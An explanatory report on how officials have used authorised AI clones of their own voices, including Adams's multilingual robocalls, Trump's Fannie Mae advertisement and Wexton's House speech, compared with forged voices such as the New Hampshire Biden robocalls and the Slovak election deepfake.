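# Officials' authorised AI voice clones and the public's ability to spot impersonation

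## What is a sanctioned voice clone?

In January 2026 Fannie Mae, the government-controlled company that buys home loans from American banks, aired a one-minute advertisement narrated by an AI copy of President Donald Trump's voice. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *An AI-generated version of Trump’s voice is used in ad* that the Trump administration had given its permission.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that AI generates to sound like a particular person. A clone is sanctioned if the person whose voice it copies, or that person's office, has permitted the use. It is a forged voice if someone uses it to impersonate that person without permission. The same software can make either. If an official's real messages may be synthetic, what can a citizen still infer from the voice?

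### How a clone is made

Computers have read text aloud for decades, but older systems had only a few fixed voices, which companies made by recording professional actors in studios. Cloning removes that limit. According to King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, the term "cloning" probably comes from researchers who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, which can take away speech.

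A cloning system starts from a sample of the target's speech. One component turns the sample into a speaker representation, a set of numbers that captures what distinguishes this voice from others. In text-to-speech, a user then supplies written words. A model predicts the acoustic features those words would have in the target's voice (roughly, how much energy the sound carries at each frequency from moment to moment), and a vocoder turns the features into audible sound. In voice conversion, another person speaks the words instead. The system discards most of what identifies that person and produces the same utterance in the target's voice. Both methods copy the target's voice, though *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) uses "cloning" only for the text-driven one.

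Many recent systems drop the separate speaker representation. They take the sample itself as a prompt and continue it, much as a chatbot continues a text. They need very little audio and no retraining to clone a new voice. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a model from the French company Mistral that anyone can download and that works from as little as 3 seconds of speech. In blind comparisons, native speakers preferred its clones to those of a commercial product from ElevenLabs 68.4% of the time. The system in *X-Voice* (2026) can make a cloned voice speak 30 languages, even if the person cloned doesn't speak them.

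King points out that short samples convey the physical character of a voice much better than its accent or its owner's habits of phrasing, and that VALL-E, a well-known system that clones from 3 seconds of audio, could not reproduce a Scottish accent in its own demonstrations. With the speaker's permission, a developer can usually get far more material and tune the system to that one person, so a sanctioned clone of a private individual ought to be better than a forged one. This advantage mostly disappears for a president or a minister, because an impostor can collect hours of public speeches as easily as a press office can, and the forgery may sound just as good.

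### Three questions about one recording

People who ask whether a recording is "real" may want to know whether the audio is synthetic, whether it sounds like the official, or whether the official authorised it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Whether audio is synthetic depends on how it was produced, not on how natural it sounds. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a voice that is real because a human produced it from one that merely sounds real, and reports that clones can sound as real as human recordings. A recording can also be partly synthetic, because speech-editing systems can replace a few words in a genuine recording and leave the rest unchanged.

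Listeners judge whose voice they are hearing differently from whether it is AI-generated. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that one group of listeners took a clone and its human original for the same person about 80% of the time, while a second group identified clones as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A clone can therefore sound like a particular person even to a listener who would, if asked, suspect it was AI-generated.

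A voice clone is authorised when the official approves its use, and listeners cannot hear that approval in the audio. American politics has a similar dispute over signatures. Trump has complained that aides to President Joe Biden used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, on laws and pardons. The ink looks the same whether or not the president approved the document, so the question is who gave the instruction. D'Innocenzio notes that a report by House Republicans offered no concrete evidence that anyone had used the machine without Biden's knowledge. Permission also covers only what the official agreed to, so allowing a clone to read one script does not approve the next, although the same clone could read it.

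Forensic science offers a way to state how much resemblance is worth. An examiner who compares a disputed recording with known recordings of a person asks how probable the observed similarity would be if that person was speaking, and divides this by how probable it would be if somebody else was:

LR = P(similarity | the official spoke) / P(similarity | another person spoke)

The resulting likelihood ratio measures how strongly the similarity favours one explanation over the other. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that examiners must now also consider whether the voice was artificially generated, because a close match does not by itself show that the apparent speaker said the words.

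Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recording would sound this much like the official 95 times in 100 if the official spoke, 90 times in 100 if it were a clone, and once in 100 if some other person spoke naturally. Hearing the voice multiplies the odds that it is the official rather than another person by 95, but the odds that it is the official rather than a clone by only about 1.06. A citizen who thought beforehand that the official and a clone were equally likely should now put the official's chance at 51%. Hearing the voice doesn't change the odds between a sanctioned clone and a forgery made with the same software. A citizen can still infer from a familiar voice whose message a recording purports to be, but very little about whether it is that person's message.

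Four cases show how the answers come apart.

| Case | Is the audio synthetic? | Does it sound like the official? | Did the official authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sanctioned clone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forged voice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genuine recording, edited to mislead | No | Yes | No |

Trump's prime-time address of December 2025, in which he promised housing reform, is a real recording of his voice. The Fannie Mae advertisement a month later used a sanctioned clone of it. The telephone call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received in January 2024 used a forged voice, an imitation of Biden that told them not to vote in the state's primary.

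In the last, hypothetical case, a health minister tells a reporter, "We will not close the hospital," and someone deletes the word "not" and posts the clip. The clip contains only the minister's own speech and was made without AI, but the minister did not authorise it. It would pass both a check for synthetic speech and a comparison with the minister's known voice.

Listeners who go only by resemblance will give the same answer in all four rows. Those who ask whether the audio is synthetic do better on the real recording and the forged voice, but they reject a message the official approved and accept one the official never gave. Even a perfect detector of synthetic audio would make these two errors. Checking whether audio was synthetic was a fairly good way to tell whether it was forged, at least for realistic audio presented as an official speaking, until officials began publishing clones.

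Much synthetic political media is not meant to pass as real. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) classified 70 deepfakes (AI-made or manipulated media depicting real people) from the 2024 US presidential election and found that 78.3% were unrealistic, such as flattering fantasies or open mockery. A parody like this is unauthorised, but it is not a forged voice, because nobody is supposed to believe it. Campaign consultants now also imitate the voices of rivals and critics, often without permission, as Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’* describes. These advertisements are harder to classify, because whether one amounts to forgery depends on how far it is meant to be mistaken for the real person.

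### Why a familiar voice counted as proof

Recognition is judging who is speaking by how the voice sounds, and people do it constantly. Over a lifetime, listeners store hundreds of voices in long-term memory, according to *Familiarity and Voice Representation*. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* (Lavan and McGettigan, 2023) reviews one account of how recognition works, in which listeners carry a kind of average of all the voices they have heard. They register how a voice differs from that average and compare the differences with the patterns they have stored for people they know. If one fits closely enough, they recognise the person and recall what they know about them.

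The telephone made this ability a routine way to prove identity. Callers on an ordinary line have only each other's voices and speech to go on, which is why the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, in *Identification and Recognition in Telephone Conversation Openings*, chose such calls to study how people show who they are. Often the caller just says hello, which invites the other party to recognise the voice and return the greeting.

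People have never been able to recognise voices perfectly. Drew (2002) analysed a call in which a husband failed to recognise his wife. In an experiment recounted in *A sound effect*, ten friends tried to identify one another from clips of 8 to 10 seconds, and their success varied widely. Officials are harder to recognise than friends, since most citizens know them only from broadcasts. In the experiments of *The Temporal Lobes Differentiate between the Voices of Famous and Unknown People*, listeners could name very few of the famous voices they heard. However, Lavan and McGettigan report that longer clips improve recognition of famous people, and that people recognise a romantic partner's voice with very high accuracy even under difficult conditions.

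Knowing a voice well also changes how people judge a clone of it. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones and recordings of themselves and of a friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The friends rated the clones as less trustworthy than the recordings, or about equally trustworthy, while the strangers tended to prefer the clones. Participants were rating character, not trying to detect fakes, so the results show at most that familiar listeners are sensitive to flaws in a copy. Voters' familiarity with an official's voice falls somewhere between a friend's and a stranger's, but exactly where is a guess.

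People relied on recognising voices, despite the method's fallibility, mostly because voices were hard to copy. Yang and colleagues review evidence that untrained impersonators can change their own voices only so far. Few fraudsters had a skilled mimic. Authentication means establishing that a message comes from the claimed source, using a check that an impostor cannot easily pass. Recognising a voice could serve as authentication as long as impostors could not easily produce that voice. Cloning lets them produce it easily, even though listeners are as good at recognising voices as before.

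Some people went further and believed that each voice is unique, like a fingerprint. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta reported 99.65% correct identifications from visual comparison of speech spectrograms, which are pictures of sound energy over time, and the word "voiceprint" caught on. Forensic specialists have since rejected the idea, yet Yang and colleagues note that US federal law still lists a "voice print" among examples of unique biometric data. For everyday trust in the telephone, voices did not have to be unique, as long as they were hard to forge.

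### Authentication norms and how they erode

An authentication norm is a shared habit or expectation about what counts as proof that a message is genuine. One example is "If it sounds like the president, the president said it." Most people who follow this norm have never put it into words, but institutions sometimes write theirs down. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) contains a draft rule for US federal courts on recordings that one side calls deepfakes. The objecting side would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is fake. Only then would the side offering it have to show that it is more likely authentic than not. The committee has not approved the draft, and according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), it deferred the issue for further study.

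Forged voices undermine the old norm of trusting a message because it sounds like the president. Cloning has also produced a newer habit of assuming that a message is fake if it sounds like AI, which sanctioned clones make unreliable because an official message can now sound like AI too.

A norm of this kind can fail in two ways. People may accept forgeries, as when a voter stays home because a candidate's cloned voice said to. Or they may reject genuine speech, as when a resident ignores a real evacuation order, thinking that anyone could have generated it. Greater suspicion reduces the first error and increases the second, so a public can become much harder to fool without getting any better at telling real from synthetic speech. There are signs that people are becoming more likely to reject genuine speech. Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, compared listeners with those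 in a 2021 study and found that accuracy on genuine recordings had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes had barely changed. Some people also benefit from this disbelief, since a politician embarrassed by a real recording can call it a clone.

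## How have officials used clones of their own voices?

On 16 October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, was presenting a plan for the responsible use of AI when a reporter asked why the city's new chatbot worked only in English. Adams replied that his office had already begun making robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded message) "with my voice in many different languages". He said people stopped him on the street all the time to tell him they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin, which he doesn't.

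Adams was in office when his staff made the calls. A president, a Ukrainian minister and an American congresswoman later used clones of their own voices while in office. Politicians outside government have used clones too. A former prime minister of Pakistan used one from prison, and Indian campaigns have used them in phone calls on a far larger scale.

### Adams's robocalls

The calls advertised city hiring halls and concerts. Adams explained at the press conference that once his staff had a script, the software could produce it in any language in his voice (New York City Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). The New York Times reported that the effort had cost about $32,000 and used software from ElevenLabs (article reproduced at length in Language Log's *More AI shenanigans*).

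*NYC Mayor Eric Adams uses AI to make robocalls* (Calma, 2023) cites a count by the news site The City of 23 calls in Haitian Creole, 89 in Cantonese, over 160 in Mandarin, over 250 in Yiddish and thousands in Spanish. In StateScoop's *NYC Mayor Eric Adams using AI to make robocalls in other languages*, a mayoral spokesperson gave matching figures, with Spanish at over 5,000, and said the office's robocalls had reached almost 4 million New Yorkers since March 2022. If each of those people received one call, calls in the five languages made up about one in 700.

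Adams's story about the street is hard to take literally, because a little over 160 calls in Mandarin, in a city of more than 8 million, could hardly have produced a steady stream of people surprised by his Mandarin. The story also comes from Adams himself. Some recipients may well have believed he spoke Mandarin, since the calls gave no sign that he didn't. Adams also described meeting Bengali and Urdu speakers at hiring halls who had heard the calls in their own languages, but neither is among the five languages his office listed.

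A reporter asked whether Adams had told recipients that he didn't speak Mandarin. Adams said no, and acted out how odd such an introduction would sound. He argued that people who ring a service line don't care whether a machine or a human answers, as long as they get the information. He left the question of whether the practice was right to "the philosophical people", saying he had a city to run.

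*Eric Adams' revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin* (Izaguirre, 2023) quotes Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, as saying that "the mayor is making deep fakes of himself". Cahn agreed that the city needed announcements in all its residents' languages, but he objected to convincing people that the mayor spoke those languages, and to using public money to do it. His group then cloned Adams's voice from the mayor's podcast and had the clone greet New Yorkers in Klingon and Elvish. This took about ten minutes and $50, and Cahn said much of that time went on working out how to write the words.

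Most readers who commented at Language Log sided with the mayor. They pointed out that he had consented to the use of his voice, so "deepfake" fit Cahn's parody better than the mayor's calls. One asked how the calls differed in principle from the mayor reading a phonetic translation himself.

### The president's advertisement and the minister's avatar

A disclaimer in small text at the bottom of the Fannie Mae advertisement in President Trump's cloned voice read "The audio of President Trump is AI-generated and used with permission", according to The Daily Beast. Bill Pulte, who heads the federal agency that oversees Fannie Mae, posted the video on X in January 2026. In early September, eight weeks before the midterm elections, Trump shared it on X and on his social network, Truth Social. The Truth Social copy lacked the disclaimer.

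A separate narrator opens the video by praising Trump's record on housing. The clone then speaks in the first person, with a line about America having been built one home at a time and the words "I believe that". Nobody has explained publicly why the president did not record the script himself. Translation and disability cannot be the reason, because he speaks the language of the advertisement and had given a prime-time address a month before it first aired. The clone most likely saved him a recording session. D'Innocenzio reported that the maker of the clone was unknown and that the White House did not respond to a request for comment. In September the disclaimer seems to have attracted more notice than the message, judging by Raw Story's *'Impeach': Eye-opening disclaimer spotted in new Trump ad bragging about 'American dream'* (2026).

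Viewers cannot confirm from the video that the voice was "used with permission", since a forger could type the same words under a forged voice. On X, the account that posted the video was better evidence of authorisation than the text.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has cloned the voice of Mykhailo Fedorov, who was its minister and first deputy prime minister when it publicised the clone. According to the ministry's *Voice AI in Diia* (2025), the clone was made for Fedorov's digital avatar and was the ministry's first use of ElevenLabs technology. The avatar speaks in the voice of a real officeholder, unlike the synthetic spokesperson who presents consular news for Ukraine's foreign ministry. The announcement doesn't include details of where the avatar appears, in which languages, or with what label. Announcing a clone is a kind of disclosure, but it doesn't help people who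 later come across one of its messages without having read the announcement.

The ministry also plans to add voice AI to Diia, the app through which more than 23 million people use Ukrainian government services. The planned assistants would answer spoken requests and would not have to sound like a minister.

In October 2026 Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana, Albania, addressed the public through an AI avatar while in pretrial detention and pledged free school lunches, according to IBTimes UK's *Albanian Mayor Leads From Prison With Help From an AI Avatar* (2026). The case may count as an authorised voice clone, but only if the avatar's voice copies Veliaj's own.

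### A congresswoman's lost voice

Jennifer Wexton, then a Democratic congresswoman from Virginia, had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that impaired her speech and movement. By May 2024 she was giving speeches in the House with a robotic-sounding text-to-speech app. ElevenLabs then approached her office, and her staff sent the company more than an hour of recorded speeches and appearances. Within days it had built a clone of her voice as it was before her diagnosis, according to Connecticut Public's *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice* (2024).

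Recordings of speeches from Wexton's public career made the clone possible. Late in 2023 she had tried to create a synthetic voice with an Apple program, but the disease had already affected her speech too much for the program to use it. ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice. Jennifer Wexton takes it back* describes how she speaks with the clone by typing her words, arranging the text with a stylus and pressing play. The process is slow, and because the clone is based on speeches, everything sounds like "some big proclamation". Her sons dislike it for that reason, and she doesn't use it to ask her husband for things like the ketchup.

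Wexton told listeners about the clone from the start. In the video introducing it, she referred to her "new/old AI voice", according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia Rep. Wexton uses AI-generated voice as medical condition impacts speech*. On 25 July 2024 she used it to give what was believed to be the first speech in the House by a cloned voice, and explained in the speech that she now relied on an AI recreation of her voice for public speaking.

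Politicians from both parties reacted warmly. Barbara Comstock, the Republican whom Wexton had defeated in 2018, said she was thrilled for her. Don Beyer, a fellow Virginia Democrat, called the voice "a good deepfake" and immediately corrected himself, since it was not really a fake. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, found the story moving but warned against letting it excuse harmful uses of the technology. Wexton, who had similar worries, called the clone humanising, empowering and potentially dangerous, and her team allowed only three people to use it.

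### A prisoner's speech and fifty million calls

Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister from 2018 until parliament removed him in 2022, was in jail when his party, the PTI, first released a speech in his cloned voice. The authorities had barred the PTI from holding public rallies, and state censors had banned Khan from radio and television, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023). In December 2023 the party held a rally online instead. The four-minute cloned speech came at the end of a five-hour live stream, which more than 4.5 million people watched on Facebook, X and YouTube despite social media disruptions that night.

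Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) describes how Khan's party made the speech. Khan sent a shorthand script through his lawyers, party staff expanded it into his style of speaking, and an ElevenLabs tool turned this into audio. A caption that appeared at intervals read "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". It accurately showed the extent of Khan's permission, since he had supplied the notes but others had chosen the words. A listener in Lahore found the speech unconvincing and its grammar strange. Another praised the party for using new tools when no other party did.

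After the general election in February 2024, Imran Khan's voice clone gave a victory speech claiming a two-thirds majority. Sloan (2024), in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, reported that Khan's party had won the most seats but fallen short of a majority. Khan disputed the conduct of his opponents and the courts throughout, so the claim may have been his own view, but supporters could not ask him whether he had approved it. McKay, in *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan Uses AI Voice Clone*, noted that ElevenLabs typically requires users to complete a verification step. It is hard to see how Khan could have done this from prison.

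Indian politicians have used the technology far more. In 2020 a consultant made videos in which Manoj Tiwari, a Delhi politician of the ruling BJP, appeared to campaign in English and Haryanvi, which he doesn't speak. The videos circulated in 5,800 WhatsApp groups with no mention of AI. Wired's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024) reported that this had become a $60 million business by the 2024 general election, and that one of India's largest business-messaging operators put the number of cloned-voice calls in the two months before voting began at more than 50 million.

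Most of the calls were short one-way messages that addressed voters by name. During state elections in 2023, the company iToConnect delivered 20 million of them in Telugu for 15 politicians, including the serving chief minister, who heads the state's government. Some voters came to party offices, delighted that the candidate had called them personally. Neither they nor the party workers, who rang the company in confusion, knew that the calls used AI. An iToConnect executive told this story as proof that the calls worked, so he had a reason to exaggerate the voters' delight but little reason to exaggerate the workers' confusion.

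Permission was sometimes doubtful. One company made calls in the voice of the late politician J. Jayalalithaa with her party's consent but not her family's. Elsewhere, hundreds of thousands of calls used a clone of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's voice to endorse a local candidate. The maker could clone his voice from speeches available online without asking him.

Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes political clones in Rajasthan, was also testing conversational calls. Software turned the voter's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a clone of the politician's voice spoke it. Jadoun tried this on real voters with a clone of Shakti Singh Rathore, a local BJP politician who was not standing for election. The system invented answers, and in one call it spoke so loudly that it seemed to be screaming. Rathore could approve the use of his voice but not the wording of the replies, which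 somebody approves in advance when calls follow a fixed script.

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan, including Indian political consultants and fact-checkers, for *Generative Propaganda*. They concluded that Indian creators aimed to persuade more than to deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risk. Creators sometimes added labels, but more often they relied on a cartoonish or exaggerated look to show that a video was synthetic. This account is milder than Wired's, but the two are compatible because phone calls have no visual cues, so a candidate who wants voters to know that a call uses AI must say so aloud.

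### What does the copied voice add?

Defenders of sanctioned clones usually cite language access, disability or reach. These are good reasons to get a message to people, but whether they justify copying somebody's voice depends on what the message would lose without that voice.

The clone adds least to language access. The reporter who questioned Adams said that a quarter of New Yorkers were not proficient in English, and residents who speak only Yiddish should certainly hear about a hiring hall, but a Yiddish-speaking city employee or a generic synthetic voice could have told them. Adams said he used his own voice so that residents could hear "their Mayor" speak to them and feel welcome. They probably did, but partly because they had the impression that he had learned some of their language. His comparison with service lines weakens his case, because if callers don't care who is speaking,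 the city had no reason to clone the mayor's voice.

Language Log offers a better defence, suggesting that Adams might as well have read a phonetic translation. A phonetic reading could also have left people thinking he spoke Yiddish. However, he would have had to say the words himself, and listeners would have heard him struggle and known roughly how much Yiddish he spoke.

New York has since had something close to this comparison. In August 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, published videos about a free Broadway ticket scheme in languages including Spanish, Bangla and Mandarin (Jairaj, 2026, *Mamdani makes cultural inroads, speaks Bangla, Mandarin*). The Mandarin video passed 21 million views, and some viewers suspected AI. His press secretary said the video was absolutely not AI, and a spokesperson explained that Mamdani had studied Chinese at high school, according to the Chinese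 news report *纽约市长爆火普通话视频被质疑是用AI制作的？* (凤凰网, 2026). Adams's calls may have encouraged that suspicion, but there is no evidence that they did, and viewers in 2026 had plenty of other reasons to suspect AI.

Disability is a much stronger reason to clone an official's voice. Wexton could already deliver her words through the robotic app, but the clone made them sound like hers, which mattered to her and her colleagues. Jori Fleisher, a doctor who treats the same disease, told the Associated Press, in the report that ABC News carried, that a computer's voice adds to the stigma patients face and leads many to withdraw from other people. This argument applies to officials who have lost their speech, but not to listeners with disabilities, whom governments can help without cloning anyone's voice. *UK Government signs AI partnership with ElevenLabs* (Horton, 2026) describes an agreement the British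 government signed in June 2026 to explore voice services for people with visual impairments or low literacy. That plan didn't depend on cloning a minister's voice.

Reach matters most to politicians who are kept off the air, as Khan was. A colleague could have read his notes aloud, but the voice itself was news to supporters who had not heard him for months. The case for a clone is weaker when candidates are free to travel but cannot visit everyone. Calls by human staff in India cost about 4 rupees each, eight times as much as AI calls, and the consultants who sell the AI calls report that rural voters feel important when a leader rings. The essay *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024) judged AI's effect on that election a net positive for democracy, because campaigns mostly used it constructively. But a personal call implies that the candidate has given the voter some attention,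 so if the voter doesn't know about the clone, the call's appeal rests on something untrue. Sam Gregory, director of the video and human rights nonprofit Witness, told Wired that delighting voters doesn't excuse deceiving them.

Adams treated disclosure as a burden on his message. Khan's party disclosed its use of a voice clone in a caption during an internet disruption, and Wexton did so in a sentence. Both kept their audiences, though nobody knows how many more people might have listened without the disclosure.

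Even an honest clone may harm other people. Nicolas Magalhaes, a video producer for Democratic campaigns, told a panel covered by Campaigns & Elections that he was very worried about "losing the credibility of your own voice". Whether official clones make impostors harder to spot is a separate question that needs experiments.

### Are these "softfakes"?

Some writers use the word "softfakes" for synthetic media that promote a candidate with the candidate's approval. Maria Pawelec, of the University of Tübingen, and Mateusz Łabuz, of the University of Hamburg, reject the word in a 2026 paper. They list the uses it covers, including multilingual outreach, endorsements by dead people, flawless avatars, personalised advertising, conversations between voters and a synthetic politician, and campaigning under real or alleged repression. They argue that such uses have great potential to manipulate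 and deceive, fragment political debate, and raise concerns about human dignity. They add that calling them soft could make the public and politicians indifferent and so obstruct regulation.

Wexton's clone is a hard case for this argument. The argument is about campaigning, and she had already decided not to seek re-election, but a defender of the word "soft" would surely start with her. The clone does not seem to have deceived listeners. They might have assumed that she could still speak as she used to, but she corrected that in the speech. They would also have assumed, correctly, that she was present and had chosen the words. The clone did not fragment debate either, because the whole House heard the same speech. As for dignity, Wexton said the voice was "more me than I ever could have hoped" to hear again. The objection about dignity applies better to Jayalalithaa, who could not agree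 to the endorsement in her voice.

So the speech did none of the harm that Pawelec and Łabuz describe, though their claim is about potential harm, which did exist. Anyone who gained access to the clone could have made Wexton appear to say anything, which is why her team restricted it to three people. Adams's calls, however, left recipients with a false belief that he could easily have corrected. Using the same word for both cases reassures people about both, and that reassurance is misplaced for the Mandarin and Telugu calls. Pawelec and Łabuz are right about the word, but their list of uses is too coarse to identify the dangerous cases. Wexton and Adams both used a clone with consent and for a worthy purpose, but only Wexton's audience knew they were hearing one.

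Łabuz and Strnad (2025) face a similar difficulty in *Political Advertising With the Use of Deep Fakes*. They write that deepfakes let politicians change their characteristic features or minimise deficits in their performances, a practice they trace to South Korea, with variations in countries including Argentina, Indonesia and Sweden. Taken literally, this description covers both Wexton and a dull speaker who wants to seem charming.

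Wack and colleagues found that most of the political deepfakes they studied were unrealistic, which gives some support to people who think the alarm is overdone. But a phone call in a chief minister's voice is very different from the fantasies and parodies in their sample. The word "deepfake" has the opposite fault to "softfake", because it makes people expect deception. *Wenn der Schein trügt*, Pawelec's background paper for Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, defines deepfakes neutrally, so that legitimate uses count. Few people hear the word that way, as Beyer's self-correction suggests, and Daepp and colleagues found that it led fact-checkers and officials to expect deception and plan mainly for that. The prediction that "softfake" would breed indifference is plausible for the same reason, though unconfirmed.

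### What the recipient could check

People who opened Khan's live stream had chosen to watch it, and they could read the caption and see that the party was hosting it. New Yorkers who answered the phone and heard Adams's voice in Yiddish had only the voice to judge by. Looking up the hiring hall would have confirmed that the event was real, but not that the mayor's office had made the call. Indian voters who went to a party office found that the workers there knew less than they did.

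The table compares the cases. Its last column shows whether a recipient could confirm that the message came from the speaker or the speaker's office. Those entries are inferences from how each message was delivered.

| Case and speaker | Disclosure | Did it arrive unsolicited? | Could the recipient check the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams's robocalls, 2022–2023 (serving mayor) | None in the calls | Yes | Not from the call, only by contacting the city |
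| Trump's Fannie Mae advertisement, 2026 (serving president) | Small text at the bottom of the video, missing on Truth Social | Yes for broadcast viewers; followers of his accounts had chosen to see his posts | Yes on his or Pulte's account, but not from a copy posted elsewhere |
| Fedorov's avatar, announced 2025 (serving minister) | The ministry announced the clone; labels on its messages unknown | Unknown | Only if the message appeared on an official channel |
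| Wexton's House speech, 2024 (serving congresswoman) | Spoken, within the speech | No | Yes, she was in the chamber |
| Khan's rally speech, 2023 (former prime minister, in jail) | On-screen caption at intervals | No | The party's role, yes; Khan's approval of the wording, no |
| Telugu campaign calls, 2023 (15 politicians, one a serving chief minister) | Voters did not know the voice was AI | Yes | Not from the call, and party workers did not know about the calls either |

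## What have forged official voices done in elections and crises?

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Gail Huntley answered a call in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged her not to vote in it. Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat who planned to write in Biden's name, instantly recognised the voice as his. She soon decided that the call was a scam because the message made no sense, but according to Fortune (2024), she thought somebody had taken Biden's words out of context and did not realise that the voice was fake.

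Huntley caught the fraud because she knew what Biden wanted. Other impostors have used forged voices in a Slovak election campaign, Sudan's civil war and private messages to foreign ministers. It is usually much easier to find out how they made and spread a fake than how it affected listeners.

### The New Hampshire calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of experience, was behind the calls. Investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed the scheme from emails, text messages and an interview with him. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script on the Saturday morning to a New Orleans street magician, who used ElevenLabs software to make two versions in Biden's voice and returned them that morning. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The voice told Democrats to "save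 your vote for the November election", wrongly implying that voting on Tuesday would stop them from voting in November. Kramer said he included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase and got people's attention.

Kramer disguised the source of the calls as well as the voice. Biden was not on the ballot, and a former chair of the state's Democratic Party was helping to run a write-in campaign for him. Kramer found the former chair's mobile number in public filings and had it appear as the caller ID, reasoning that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local number. Recipients who distrusted the voice and checked the screen would have seen the name of the former chair's spouse, which might well have reassured them.

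Kramer asked for the calls to start at 6:15 pm. At about 6:17 pm a stranger rang to ask about a political call from the former chair's number, and the former chair thought little of it. Ten more calls had come in by about eight o'clock. The former chair returned one, and a woman said President Biden had phoned her. The calling company had probably finished by then, since it placed the last of its 9,581 calls at 7:12 pm. The former chair left dinner, spent that night and the next day correcting the message, and reported it to the state attorney general on Monday morning. The White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake.

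The public learned of the forgery within a day, before the polls opened, but finding the culprit took another month. The magician went to the press on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

Kramer later testified that he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, quotes him calling it "my one good deed this year". His behaviour at the time casts doubt on this. When the story broke, he sent the magician a link with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician says Kramer told him that nobody could trace a call with a false caller ID. Kramer also had a contract to help Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger, get on the ballot in two other states, although he insisted that the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls.

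In February 2024 the FCC ruled that the existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI. It later fined Kramer $6 million, charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified and doubling the total. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a straw poll without the national party's approval, that the recording never gave Biden's name, and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate there. Five months later, in a civil case Kramer ignored, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He told reporters he would pay neither the voters nor the fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

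None of these proceedings needed to establish that the calls kept anyone from voting, and none did. The FCC noted that the caller ID law requires an intent to defraud, whether or not anyone acts on the lie. The Voting Rights Act, which was part of the basis for the civil case, forbids attempts to intimidate voters even if they fail. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records that all three voters who sued had realised the call was not from Biden, and that all three voted, though people who join a lawsuit with the League of Women Voters are probably more attentive than most. Biden won easily on write-in votes, and Fortune (2024) later reported that Kramer disputed that his calls had reduced turnout. The harm on record is more modest, consisting of a ruined day and a half for the former chair and the staff time the League spent telling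 voters they could vote in both the primary and the general election.

### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election, a video began to circulate in Slovakia. It showed still pictures of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. Two voices resembling theirs discussed rigging the vote. The conversation never took place. Šimečka called the recording "colossal, blatant stupidity", and Tódová's editor publicly called it a deepfake.

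Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the video spread. Its metadata suggest that the file was created shortly after 10 am. At 12:05 pm Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account, the earliest source found. About 13,000 people saw it there. It spread much further after 3 pm, when Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP estimated more than 100,000 views in all, about half of them through Marček.

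Police published a warning about AI-made recordings within an hour of Marček's post. AFP's fact-checkers began work at 3:45 pm and published their verdict shortly before 10 pm, and Facebook flagged the video the same day. Robert Barca, who led the check, knew of no affordable and reliable tool for detecting AI audio, so he consulted specialists and pointed to passages where the intonation sounded unnatural. Marček had not removed the video by November. When asked where he got it, he said he receives about 300 messages and emails, adding, "I choose what I like and post it".

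Kőváry Sólymos describes a poor-quality track that doesn't sound authentic at first hearing, with subtitles to make the words clear. Listeners who believed it were probably already inclined to. A survey had found that up to 54% of Slovak voters feared election fraud, and on the day the track appeared, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure victory for Šimečka's party. A Slovak interior ministry official saw similarities between that accusation and the video but could not prove a connection.

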